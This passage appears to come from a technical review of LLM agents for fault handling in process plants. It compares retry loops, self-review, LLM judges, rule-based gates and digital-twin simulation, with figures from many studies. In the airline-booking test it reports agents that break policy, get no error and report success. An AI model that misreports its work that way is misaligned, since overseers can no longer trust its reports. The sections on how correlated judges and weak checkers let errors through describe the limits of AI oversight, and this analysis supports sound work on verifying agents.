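A second early test, in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025), used a simulated mixing module in which liquid from three tanks flows in turn into a fourth. One pipe was clogged, and the LLM had to raise the pump's power to compensate while still operating the valves in the right order. A complete run required 15 correct actions.

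They described the plant to the model in three ways: in plain text, as simulation code, and through engineering diagrams.

| Plant description | GPT-4o: correct actions | GPT-4o: retries | GPT-4o-mini: correct actions | GPT-4o-mini: retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 of 15 | 1 | 13 of 15 | 6 |
| Engineering diagrams | 14 of 15 | 5 | 13 of 15 | 9 |
| Simulation code | 12 of 15 | 6 | 12 of 15 | 10 |

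Both models needed the fewest retries with plain text, which suggests that a clearer prompt can reduce the need for retries. But the test covered only one fault, apparently with one run for each combination, so differences of one or two actions mean little.

More retries didn't produce more correct actions here. The combinations with the most retries still missed the pump adjustment two or three times. This could be because the checker accepted an inadequate action or because the program ran out of retries. In the published pseudocode, when the retries run out, a line labelled as the fallback sends the last rejected action to the simulated plant. The text of the paper instead describes a safety system with shutdown procedures or manual intervention. The difference would be critical in a working plant, because the pseudocode's loop would carry out an action that the checker had just rejected.

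### Eight faults, ten runs each

*From Detection to Action* repeated the mixing test with more faults and added the reactor. Vyas and colleagues used two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and ran each fault ten times with each model. The recovery rate in the table is the share of runs that still succeeded among those with at least one rejection.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini: successes | GPT-4.1-mini: recovery rate | GPT-4o-mini: successes | GPT-4o-mini: recovery rate |
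|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failure | 10 of 10 | none needed | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | none needed | 5 of 10 | 44% |
| Mixing: clogged pipe | 10 of 10 | none needed | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | none needed | 6 of 10 | 33% |
| Mixing: leak | 10 of 10 | none needed | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Reactor: fouling (deposits that hinder cooling) | 8 of 10 | 43% | 9 of 10 | 50% |
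| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | none needed | 10 of 10 | none needed |
| Reactor: stuck cooling valve | 10 of 10 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 0% |

The paper reports that GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs on the mixing module and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60. But five faults with ten runs each make only 50 runs. The totals fit if they include the ten fault-free trials the researchers also ran for each model, since GPT-4o-mini's 41 successes with faults and ten without add up to 51. The paper doesn't confirm this. If it's right, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on faults was 82%, not the published 85%. The reactor totals, 28 of 30 and 23 of 30, include only runs with faults.

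For GPT-4o-mini on the mixing module, most of the successful runs appear to have depended on the loop. The rates for the weakened pump and the faulty sensor imply that 15 of those 20 runs had a rejection and six of the 15 recovered. The published overall recovery rate of 80% then fits if roughly all 30 runs with the other three faults also had a rejection and recovered. In that case, only about five of the 50 runs with faults succeeded without a rejection, and the loop raised the total to 41.

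The model's failures on the mixing module came from two mistakes. When the main pump was weak, the model correctly switched on the bypass pump and everything else it needed, but often switched on the main pump as well. Of the 184 devices it activated in those runs, 71 should have stayed off. When a sensor was faulty, the model often chose the bypass even though the normal route still worked, and then carried out this unnecessary plan correctly.

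Vyas and colleagues conclude that retries can't make up for a model that can't locate the fault. That may be true in general, but it's a strange explanation for these runs, because the monitoring software had already supplied the type of fault. For the weakened pump, they also offer a more specific explanation, that the second agent reconsidered a question the first had already settled. They suggest letting that agent choose only from devices on the selected route, which would prevent the mistake without a retry.

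The contrast is clearest for the stuck cooling valve. GPT-4o-mini succeeded without a rejection in four of ten runs. In the other six, it used all five retries without producing an acceptable set of setpoints. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, typically after about two retries. Both models faced the same fault, so whether an error is systematic depends on the model as well as the problem. However, six runs without a recovery are too few to show that recovery is impossible, since they are consistent with a true recovery rate of up to 39%.

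Some of the published recovery rates for the reactor can't be right. If GPT-4.1-mini failed in two of its ten fouling runs, its recovery rate could be 33% or 50%, depending on how many runs had a rejection, but not the published 43%. GPT-4o-mini's overall recovery rate on the reactor is given as 50%, but its results for the individual faults imply one recovery in eight.

### What counts as a success

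In the reactor tests, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the checker accepted one of the model's proposals before the retries ran out. If the fixed fallback rule took over, they counted the run as a failure, even though the plant might have kept operating safely. They did this to show what the language model could do, because counting those runs as successes would have hidden the model's failures.

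The choice is sensible for that purpose, but it makes the figures easy to misread. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 23 of 30 runs, but the other seven didn't necessarily put the reactor in danger. The success count also doesn't show how often the checker accepted a bad action, because acceptance was part of the definition of success. In terms of the formulas, the reactor results measure how often the loop finishes but don't give a separate estimate of a. For each fault, a plant would need to count right actions, wrong actions that the checker accepted, and fallbacks.

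### Tests with newer models

The models in these tests are now old, and most were small or inexpensive even when new. *OperAItor* extends the work to GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, and three open models with three to eight billion parameters. It uses a simulated reactor and distillation column with 20 fault scenarios, some with two or three faults at once. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five arrangements, one without a checker and four with different kinds of checker, and allowed up to four proposals per decision. They made 500 runs in all.

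These tests count how often the plant stops, which is a better measure than how often the checker accepts a proposal. Without any agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In the main comparison of models, it stopped in seven with each of GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B when there was no checker. With a checker, it stopped in between five and eight, depending on the model and the type of checker. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without a checker and between seven and 15 with one. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

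The gains were small partly because most arrangements failed in the same seven scenarios, which involved either a loss of cooling in the distillation column or a leaking tank. The better models could usually handle the other 13 without a checker. A retry loop adds little when a model solves some problems on the first attempt and fails the rest however often it tries.

In four of the seven cases, there may have been no action that would have worked. A separate analysis of the cooling losses tested a list of permitted actions one at a time, and none kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. If not, the correct response was to hand over, and a test that counts every fallback as a failure would penalise a model for handing over correctly.

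Other errors persisted even with more information. Vyas and Mercangöz took six scenarios in which GPT-5 nano had failed and repeated them with extra explanations of the process, an operating manual and a larger model, GPT-5 mini. None of these changes helped consistently. In each condition that included the plant's knowledge graph, between zero and four of the 12 runs avoided a stop. In several trials, both models repeatedly proposed pumping more liquid out of a tank that was already draining.

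Stopping the loop doesn't by itself make a plant safe. In three of the four arrangements with a checker, when the attempts ran out, the program sent no new command and left the plant to its ordinary controllers and protection system. Without an agent, relying on those systems had ended in a plant stop in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In the fourth arrangement, which tested proposals in a simulation, the program could instead apply the best partial remedy if the simulation showed it was better than doing nothing. That option mattered a great deal in an earlier round with GPT-5 nano, when the checker accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions because it required a complete recovery.

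### When to stop retrying

The best number of attempts depends partly on how long each check takes. Looking up whether a valve exists takes almost no time, so a system can retry many times. A simulation takes much longer, and a real process keeps changing while the simulation runs. In the reactor study, one call to the model that chose the setpoints took two to three seconds, but a whole run averaged 43 to 52 seconds, depending on the model.

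In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting retries by the type of failure instead of the number of attempts. If the checker rejects one proposal because the temperature rises too far and the next because a pump lacks capacity, the model is at least responding to feedback. Two rejections in a row for breaching the same limit in the same way probably indicate a systematic error, and the loop can hand over to the operators while they still have time to act.

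Recording the reason for every rejection also makes it easier to fix recurring problems later. An engineer who finds that one fault always uses up the retries can change the prompt, remove the wrong option from the model's choices, or write a fixed rule for that fault, rather than just raising the limit on attempts from five to ten.

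## What different checkers can and cannot catch

A retry loop can only correct the errors that its checker rejects. The checker can be the model that wrote the proposal, a second model, a set of fixed rules or a simulation. Each uses different information, so each misses different errors.

| Checker | What it compares the proposal with | Errors it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | The prompt and its own training | Its own misunderstandings | One or two model calls |
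| Second model | The prompt and another model's training | Mistakes both models make | One model call |
| Rules | Listed states, devices and limits | Anything nobody listed, and how the process responds over time | Almost no running time, but engineers must write the rules |
| Simulation | A mathematical model of the plant | Faults and behaviour missing from that model | The slowest check, and engineers must build the model |

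### A model reviewing its own answer

Self-review is the easiest check to set up, because it needs only another prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89% on the maths problems and from 82% to 80% on the multiple-choice questions. The models couldn't reliably judge whether an answer was right, so they often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

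Some earlier studies reported large gains, but their software decided when to stop by using the correct answers, which operators don't have during an upset. With that help, GPT-3.5's scores rose to 84.3% and 89.7% on the same two tests.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. Correction worked when models received reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running their code. It also worked after extra training on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. A few tasks, such as listing politicians born in New York, suit self-review because the answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the hard part is finding the error, since models can usually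 fix an answer given reliable feedback.

Most of those studies predate reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer and often re-examine their work. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight such models on maths problems. After a model's first answer, more than 90% of its re-examinations left that answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. A re-examination should leave a right answer unchanged, so the 90% isn't a failure in itself. But re-examination took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

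Models can also repeat an error after someone points it out. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test under stated rules, such as not copying published questions. Only 59 of 256 first attempts were valid. Software flagged the failures, and the models explained what had gone wrong and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but the same kind of failure came back in 97 of 120 cases. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Some of this repetition would happen by chance if one kind of failure was common. The language models that scored the questions also agreed only moderately with human scorers.

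Other studies have found that models can sometimes correct their own errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models, including ones without reasoning training, can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from self-review on SAT problems, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Even when a solution is hard to find, the model can check it by going through the list. Self-review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65%. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems.

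When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own answers to a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% of them and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right at first, so the review made more than a third of the right answers wrong. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro corrected 4% and changed about 3% from right to wrong. Self-review no longer lowers accuracy as a rule, but it helps most where explicit conditions define a right answer, and ordinary software can usually check those conditions more reliably. On an ambiguous diagnosis, self-review may lead the model to reject the right cause.

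### A second model as judge

A second model may catch a mistake that the first would repeat. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as solvers and checkers on maths, logic and knowledge questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Two models with the same training tend to accept the same wrong arguments.

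Newer results weaken this argument for using a judge from a different company. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

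The effect on a double check is easy to work out. Suppose each of two judges is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%. When one judge is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten judges (five smaller open models, each with two prompts) provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and that the three leading models provided as much as 1.4 independent judges would. On a set of safety questions, a majority vote among those three models was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

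Studies disagree about how much the developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models with the same developer or underlying design, while Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models. Both found that more accurate models share more of their errors. The errors of leading models were almost uncorrelated with those of the small open models, at 0.07, but a small model is also a worse judge. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper kind of automated judge, though some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

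None of these judges checked plant actions, so the correlations may be higher or lower in a plant. A broken sensor could also mislead both models at once, although a judge with access to a separate measurement could catch that error even if the judge came from the same model family as the model it checks.

### What retries do to a weak checker's errors

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong proposals limits what any number of retries can achieve. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this on programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. On one benchmark, they generated at least 200 solutions per task with each model, kept those that passed the benchmark's standard tests, and ran these through a much more thorough set. The solutions from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Several of the weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt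 by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong.

Accepted solutions also got worse as the number of attempts grew. The earlier formulas for a retry loop assume that every situation is equally difficult, so the ratio of right to wrong actions stays the same however many attempts the loop allows. When difficulty varies, the easy cases pass early, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts.

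Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in half of all situations and 10% of the time in the other half. The checker accepts every right proposal and one in ten wrong proposals. The table shows how the quality of accepted proposals falls with each attempt.

| Attempt | Share of all cases accepted on this attempt | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 91% |
| 2 | 12% | 69% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% |

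If a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the proposals accepted on that attempt are right. In this example, the loop should stop after one attempt. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on their programming data and found that, at a ratio of four to one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they report. When wrong answers were harmful enough, the best limit was zero attempts. At lower ratios the result varied, and some models could usefully make many more attempts, but they couldn't explain why.

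Lu and colleagues later tested the limit with language models instead of unit tests as checkers. They paired 12 models as solver and checker in all 144 combinations and let the solver make up to ten attempts per problem. Their analysis predicts that accuracy with unlimited attempts approaches the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The measured gains matched this prediction more closely with ten attempts than with three, which supports the argument that the checker limits accuracy.

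A checker's precision in a single round can still overstate how reliable a retry loop will be. In the example above, precision is 91% on first attempts, but a loop that retries until a proposal passes ends with the right action only 76% of the time. A plant should therefore measure its checker separately on hard faults, including on proposals from later attempts.

### Rules about states, devices and limits

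A rule checker compares a proposal with facts about the plant that engineers have written down. Vyas and colleagues call this symbolic validation.

A reachability check uses a map of the plant's operating states and the permitted moves between them. In the simulated mixing module, the tanks can empty through a main pump or a bypass pump. If the main line clogs, software removes the main route from the map and rejects any plan that uses that route. An actuator check confirms that each named valve or pump exists and that the chosen state allows the proposed combination. It would reject a plan that selected the bypass route but switched on the main pump, if the rules for that state required the main pump to be off. A range check rejects a setpoint outside its limits, such as 140 °C for a tank with a maximum of 90 °C.

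These checks catch all invented equipment and illegal moves, provided the records are correct. They can still accept a permitted action that is a poor choice, such as an unnecessary switch to the bypass when a sensor is faulty. To prevent this, someone has to write a further rule that links sensor faults to the main route.

Writing and maintaining these facts takes far more effort than running the checks. Vyas and colleagues describe the knowledge graph that stores the facts as the main cost of deployment. Engineers have to collect the facts from the plant's documents, and when software extracts them, people still have to review anything safety-critical. Another plant can reuse the general format but needs its own facts.

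### Fixed gates and errors that raise no alarm

The best measurement of what simple rules add comes from an airline booking test in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026). The paper used τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test that introduced pass^k. The benchmark's booking tools carry out any correctly written command, even one that breaks the airline's policy, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable ticket, receive no error message and report success. Of the failures observed with the small model GPT-4o-mini, 78% were silent in this way.

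The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts, but only four tasks (8%) succeeded all five times. If every task had had the same 29.6% chance of success, almost none would have succeeded every time. A few tasks were therefore dependable, and many others succeeded only sometimes. Retrying the failures wouldn't have helped an operator, because nothing in the record showed which attempts had failed.

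Reddy and colleagues added four gates, which are short pieces of fixed code that inspect a command before it runs. A gate reads the booking database, compares the command with one policy rule, and either allows the command or blocks it and returns a reason. Gates never change the data or call a language model. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid, and another blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read.

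| Measure | Without gates | With four gates |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single trial | 29.6% | 42% |
| Success on all five trials | 8% | 26% |
| Single-trial success, 26 tasks where a gate blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Single-trial success, other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |

Most of the gain came on tasks where gates acted, and the small rise on the other tasks could be due to chance. A repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same overall improvement. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test. They wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller. Some of the gain may also come from the reasons the gates return, which help the agent choose its next step.

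The cancellation gate was the most useful. It blocked 161 commands, all correctly. It also handled a task in which the customer lies about the booking, because it reads the database instead of relying on the conversation. The baggage gate was right in only two of its 42 refusals. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a five-gate version, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any other gate raised it.

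In a plant, a gate like the baggage one would reject good recoveries and needlessly send cases to the fallback, so each rule needs its own test. The agent can still fail after a correct refusal. On one task, it kept running into the same gate and never found a permitted alternative. The test software also let a command through if a gate crashed, but in a plant, a crashed gate should trigger the fallback.

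Gates add little where the tools already reject bad commands. In a retail version of the test with such tools, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be due to chance, although one faulty gate did block valid retries. Many industrial controllers are more like the airline tools, since they accept any setpoint within their configured range, whether or not it makes sense in the current situation.

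### A temperature the reactor cannot reach

A rule checker can't detect that a permitted setpoint will have no effect, as in the earlier example from Vyas and colleagues of a reactor whose cooling is already at its maximum. The following figures for such a reactor are invented and simplified. The reaction produces 300 kW of heat at full feed, and the cooling water is at 20 °C. With the valve fully open, a clean cooling system removes 10 kW for every degree the reactor is hotter than the water, but deposits have halved that to 5 kW.

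The temperature settles where cooling balances heating. At full feed, that happens when 5 × (T − 20) = 300, so T is 80 °C. This is above the reactor's 70 °C target, so an assistant proposes a new target of 65 °C. The range check accepts it because the permitted range is 60 to 90 °C. The controller then calls for more cooling, but the valve can't open any further and the temperature stays at 80 °C.

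A simulation catches this because it shows the valve staying fully open and the temperature ending 15 degrees above the proposed target. The model may then propose reducing the feed. The fouled system removes 250 kW at 70 °C, so if heat falls in proportion to feed, cutting the feed by a sixth would bring the reactor back to its original target.

Vyas and colleagues suggest judging a simulated recovery by how long the plant spends outside its safe limits, how soon it returns to them, whether it stays within them, and whether the equipment has enough capacity. An engineer could also write a rule against lowering the temperature target while the cooling valve is fully open. That rule would be faster than a simulation, but someone has to foresee the problem to write it, while a simulation can reveal the problem from the physics.

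The simulation's predictions are only as accurate as its information about the fault. If the digital twin still modeled the equipment as clean, it would predict that 65 °C needs about two-thirds of the cooling capacity, and the checker would accept a setpoint that the real reactor can't reach. A twin can represent fouling only if its model includes fouling and measurements show how severe it is. It can't predict the effect of a leak through a pipe that isn't in the model. In the reactor environment that Vyas and colleagues provide for tests, the simulated plant is also the twin, so the two always match. They recommend comparing predicted and actual temperatures during a slow change, which can reveal a mismatch, but only after the action has begun.

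Simulation also takes time, so Vyas and colleagues advise a small number of retries. If a model call takes three seconds and a simulation ten, five attempts take 65 seconds. In that time, a reactor warming by 2 °C a minute would get more than two degrees hotter, so a plan based on its original state might no longer work. Vyas and colleagues consider tens of seconds acceptable for batch processes and slow supervisory decisions, but not for tightly regulated loops. For faults that need both a new operating mode and new setpoints, they recommend checking the mode first with the faster rules and simulating only the setpoints.

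### If the checker is complete, why use a language model?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the best-known case for combining language models with outside checkers. In his 2024 proposal, called LLM-Modulo, a language model suggests plans and separate verifiers test them, returning criticism until a plan passes. He argues that language models can't reliably plan or verify plans by themselves, but that their broad knowledge makes them good at generating ideas. Any guarantee comes from the verifiers and covers only the properties they test.

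Anyone who can write a complete checker may not need the language model, because software that can recognise every acceptable action can try actions one after another until one passes. In the test on 200 maps of operating states, a standard search algorithm would have found every path without a model.

A good first guess matters more when each check takes longer. A reactor with three setpoints and ten possible values for each has 1,000 combinations. A rule checker could test them all in about a second, but at ten seconds per simulation, testing them one at a time would take nearly three hours. A good first guess could save much of that time. Conventional optimisation software can also pick promising combinations, so a fair test would give it the same simulator and time limit as the language model.

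Vyas and colleagues concede part of the objection. They advise against using a language model when existing rules already cover the problem, when the possible faults are few enough for fixed recovery logic, or when the process needs a response within milliseconds. They consider one useful when recovery depends on plant knowledge that nobody has fully turned into rules. For example, a checker can establish that lowering the feed rate and shutting down are both safe, but the reason to prefer one may be in an informal procedure that only a person or a language model would read.

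This is a reasonable argument for using the language model to choose between safe options, but the tutorial reports no performance figures to support it. The most ambitious use is recovery from faults that nobody anticipated, where the model would be most useful but its checker is weakest. Fixed limits on temperature or pressure still apply during such a fault, but the map of permitted moves may be wrong and the digital twin may not include the fault at all.

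## What changes between a simulator and a working plant

Most of the tests described so far ran in simulators. A simulated run starts from a known state, the programmer sets how accurate the readings are, nobody else touches the controls, and every fault is one that someone anticipated. Any of these conditions can fail in a working plant, so a success rate measured in a simulator may not hold there.

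### Two thousand runs in a reactor simulator

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to change the power of a pressurised-water reactor. The model receives the current and target power and writes six numbers, which set the position, timing and speed of two banks of control rods. These rods absorb neutrons and lower the power when they move into the core. KOMODO, an open-source reactor simulator, then calculates the resulting power. After training on 100,000 simulated examples, the model brought the power within 5% of the target in 1,947 of 2,000 runs, and within 10% in all of them.

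This is far stronger statistical evidence than the tests with 10 or 14 runs. With 53 failures in 2,000 runs, the true failure rate lies between about 2% and 3.5%, with 95% confidence. But that range applies only to the narrow set of situations the researchers sampled. Every run began with the rods in the same position. The model issued a single command and received no readings afterwards, because KOMODO returns only the final power. An operator who sees the power overshoot can correct it, but this model had no chance to correct a mistake or make a second one.

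Modest changes lowered the success rate even inside the simulator. When the researchers varied the time of the power measurement between 60 and 100 seconds, a model retrained for this came within 5% of the target in 83.4% of runs. Another model, trained on two starting positions of the rods, succeeded in 99.6% of runs from the usual position and 90.3% from the mirrored one, where its largest error was 21%. Both models were trained on examples of the new conditions, but training may not cover the conditions that arise in a plant.

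One passage of the paper gives the main model's worst error as under 2%, which must be wrong because 53 runs were off by more than 5%. Otherwise, Lee and colleagues are careful about what they claim. They write that the work does not yet address abnormal operation, sensor faults or uncertainty, and they present the model as a possible component whose outputs would be independently checked.

Some simulator studies deliberately reproduce part of the mismatch between a simulator and a real plant. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), which covers machines that print or coat long sheets of material, the "real system" is itself a simulation. The researchers gave the assistant a second simulation whose parameters were wrong by 8.3% to 50%, and let it adapt the controller. This is a sensible test of wrong parameters, but it can't show what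 happens when a real machine does something that neither simulation includes. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a study of temperature control, leaves tests on physical hardware to future work and notes that sensor noise and imperfect actuators could change its results.

### The plant moves while the model thinks

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the same kind of assistant on hardware and on a simulation of that hardware, so their results directly show part of the gap between a simulator and a plant. In this second half of the study that tested retries on 200 maps, they used two TCLab kits, which are small heaters with temperature sensors made for teaching control, and pointed a fan at one to imitate a fault. The language model had to hold the heaters' average temperature at a target by setting each heater's power for the next 30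 seconds. One check tested whether a proposal would bring the average closer to the target, and another tested whether the power was within its limits.

The first runs on the hardware were hard to repeat because the starting temperatures, the conditions in the room and the model's response time all varied. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore wrote a digital twin of the heaters and paused it for a fixed 30 seconds at each decision while the model planned. The pause made the experiment repeatable but removed one of the main difficulties of a real process, which keeps running while the model plans.

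The model took an average of 34 seconds, and up to 73, to reach a decision on the hardware, compared with an average of 12 seconds on the twin. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference mainly to the process changing during retries. The heaters kept running on the previous command during a retry, so the new temperatures no longer matched those implied by the earlier messages. This mismatch caused more retries, and each retry gave the temperatures more time to change. With GPT-3.5, the hardware test needed 59 retries and the twin test 19, though the two tests may not have been equally long.

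The delay also affects the checker, which approves each command based on a state that is already half a minute old. This matters little with slow heaters, but more in a reactor that is warming up.

The abstract calls the language model's performance "similar" to a conventional PID controller's. The table gives the tracking errors, presumably in degrees. The root-mean-square error gives more weight to large deviations than the average does.

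| Setting and measure | PID | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 relative to PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, average error | 0.76 | 1.03 | 1.4 times |
| Hardware, root-mean-square error | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.1 times |
| Twin, average error | 0.21 | 0.62 | 2.9 times |
| Twin, root-mean-square error | 0.33 | 1.01 | 3.0 times |

"Similar" fairly describes only one of the four comparisons, the root-mean-square error on the hardware. On the twin, the language model's error was three times as large, even though the twin paused until the model responded.

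The model came closer to PID's performance on the hardware than on the twin, even though it was slower on the hardware. This is mainly because PID did much worse there, with an average error more than three times its error on the twin. Draughts and uneven starting temperatures disturb both controllers, and a large shared error makes the difference between them look small. The paper also appears to report only one run for each controller, so chance may have played a part. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had a larger error on the twin than GPT-3.5 did.

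The models also predicted temperatures badly. In one example, the heater equations gave a rise of about half a degree between seconds 3 and 30, but the language model predicted 3.7 degrees. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute such mistakes to the models ignoring heat losses and solving the equations in one coarse step.

All these models are old, and a current one would probably do the arithmetic better. It might not answer faster, because models that reason at length can take longer. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID remains the best choice for loops that need a quick response.

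### Misleading readings, wear and other people

Other differences concern what the assistant knows. Several of these problems occur in the daily use of a plant run by the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant dries air for a test chamber, using the same kind of commercial equipment that keeps battery factories dry. Joo and Kim (2026) tested language-model agents on it in *Narrow and Deep*, and their description of the plant is as useful as their results.

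The plant's key measurement is the dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense out of the air. A lower dew point means drier air. The dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads too high, so the staff ignore it and use the one in the return duct. The plant's relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, and the plant usually runs in that range. The label on one humidity reading suggests the wrong location. An agent that trusts the display will therefore be working from wrong information, even if its reasoning is correct.

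A drifting sensor can also make the test result wrong. Suppose a reactor's temperature sensor reads 3 °C low. The controller holds the reading at 70 °C, so the reactor is at 73 °C, and every range check passes. In a simulator, the scoring software has access to the true temperature and can count the error. In a plant, the score usually comes from the same faulty sensor, so the run counts as a success.

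Equipment also wears, so knowledge of the plant that was once correct slowly becomes wrong. If deposits cut a cooler's capacity by 1% a month (an invented figure), a simulator calibrated in January will overstate the available cooling by about 13% a year later. No single day's readings would look alarming. An unchanged assistant that passed its tests in January could then start proposing setpoints that the cooler can't support.

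Some faults come from interactions that few people would think to simulate. In one incident at the Korean plant, equipment shut down in a cascade at low airflow after a humidity reading in the return air had stuck at 0%. In another, automatic logic kept stopping the drying unit, which an observer would naturally take for a breakdown. According to the plant's records, a status flag can also show normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally.

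People can also change the plant's settings when the agent does not expect it. Several research groups use the plant, and its operators can change settings through two different interfaces. An agent that raises a setpoint and then finds it lowered may conclude that its command failed, even though someone lowered it deliberately. One recorded incident was a series of setpoint changes that came from outside the server on which the agent runs.

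In a simulator, a researcher can record every quantity at every moment, but a working plant's records are often incomplete. Joo and Kim had to reconstruct the readings for two of their test incidents from the operating journal because the plant's database no longer covered that period. The only measurement available from a packaged cooling unit in the same plant is its electricity use.

### Nine tasks from the plant's records

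Joo and Kim first tested agents on recorded data, where the agents controlled nothing. They built nine tasks. In five, the agent had to interpret readings, and in the other four it had to diagnose a real incident. Each task had a list of correct findings and at least one trap, a wrong conclusion that the data made plausible. In a task about the drying unit, for instance, the trap was to blame two unscheduled stops on a fault.

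They preregistered the main part of the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the results. This part covered 1,304 trials with four open-weight models, ranging from Qwen3.5-9B (nine billion parameters) to GLM-5.2 (about 750 billion). The central question was how much an agent gains from being told about the particular plant.

To supply this knowledge, Joo and Kim organised it in a database of the plant's 42 measured points and settings and what is known about them, which they call an ontology tower. From it they generated a text of about 45,000 characters covering the known faults of each sensor, the links between machines, the automatic logic, the limits of each setting, and lessons from past incidents.

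The agents avoided the main trap in 60.5% of trials when they had only the names and units of the readings, and in 80.2% when the prompt included the plant text. The gain of about 20 percentage points has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 3 to 38 points, because there were only nine tasks. Joo and Kim revised the scoring rules for traps once after registering them, but the original rules gave a similar result, a rise from 69.8% to 84.2%.

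The gain varied widely across the nine tasks. In four, every completed trial avoided the trap without the text, so the text couldn't help. In the three tasks whose answers the text states, the rate rose by 45 to 70 points. Of the remaining two, whose lessons the text lacks, the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. The average therefore mostly measures whether an agent uses an answer it has been given. An agent needs that skill in a plant where a sensor has a misleading label, but diagnosing a fault that nobody has yet written down is a different skill, and the study gives little reason to think that plant knowledge helps much with it.

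Larger models didn't benefit more from the text. On a score that counts all the correct findings in a task, the smallest model gained 0.235 and the largest 0.219. The nine-billion-parameter model scored 0.737 with the text, higher than the largest model's 0.672 without it. This is good news for plants that have to keep their data on site and can run only a small model.

How the knowledge reached the agent made a large difference, as the next table shows.

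| What the agents received | Average task score |
|---|---|
| Names and units of the readings only | 0.566 |
| Plant text in the prompt | 0.777 |
| The same text with its sentences shuffled | 0.685 |
| The whole database in the prompt, in a machine-readable format | 0.717 |
| The database through query tools | 0.638 |
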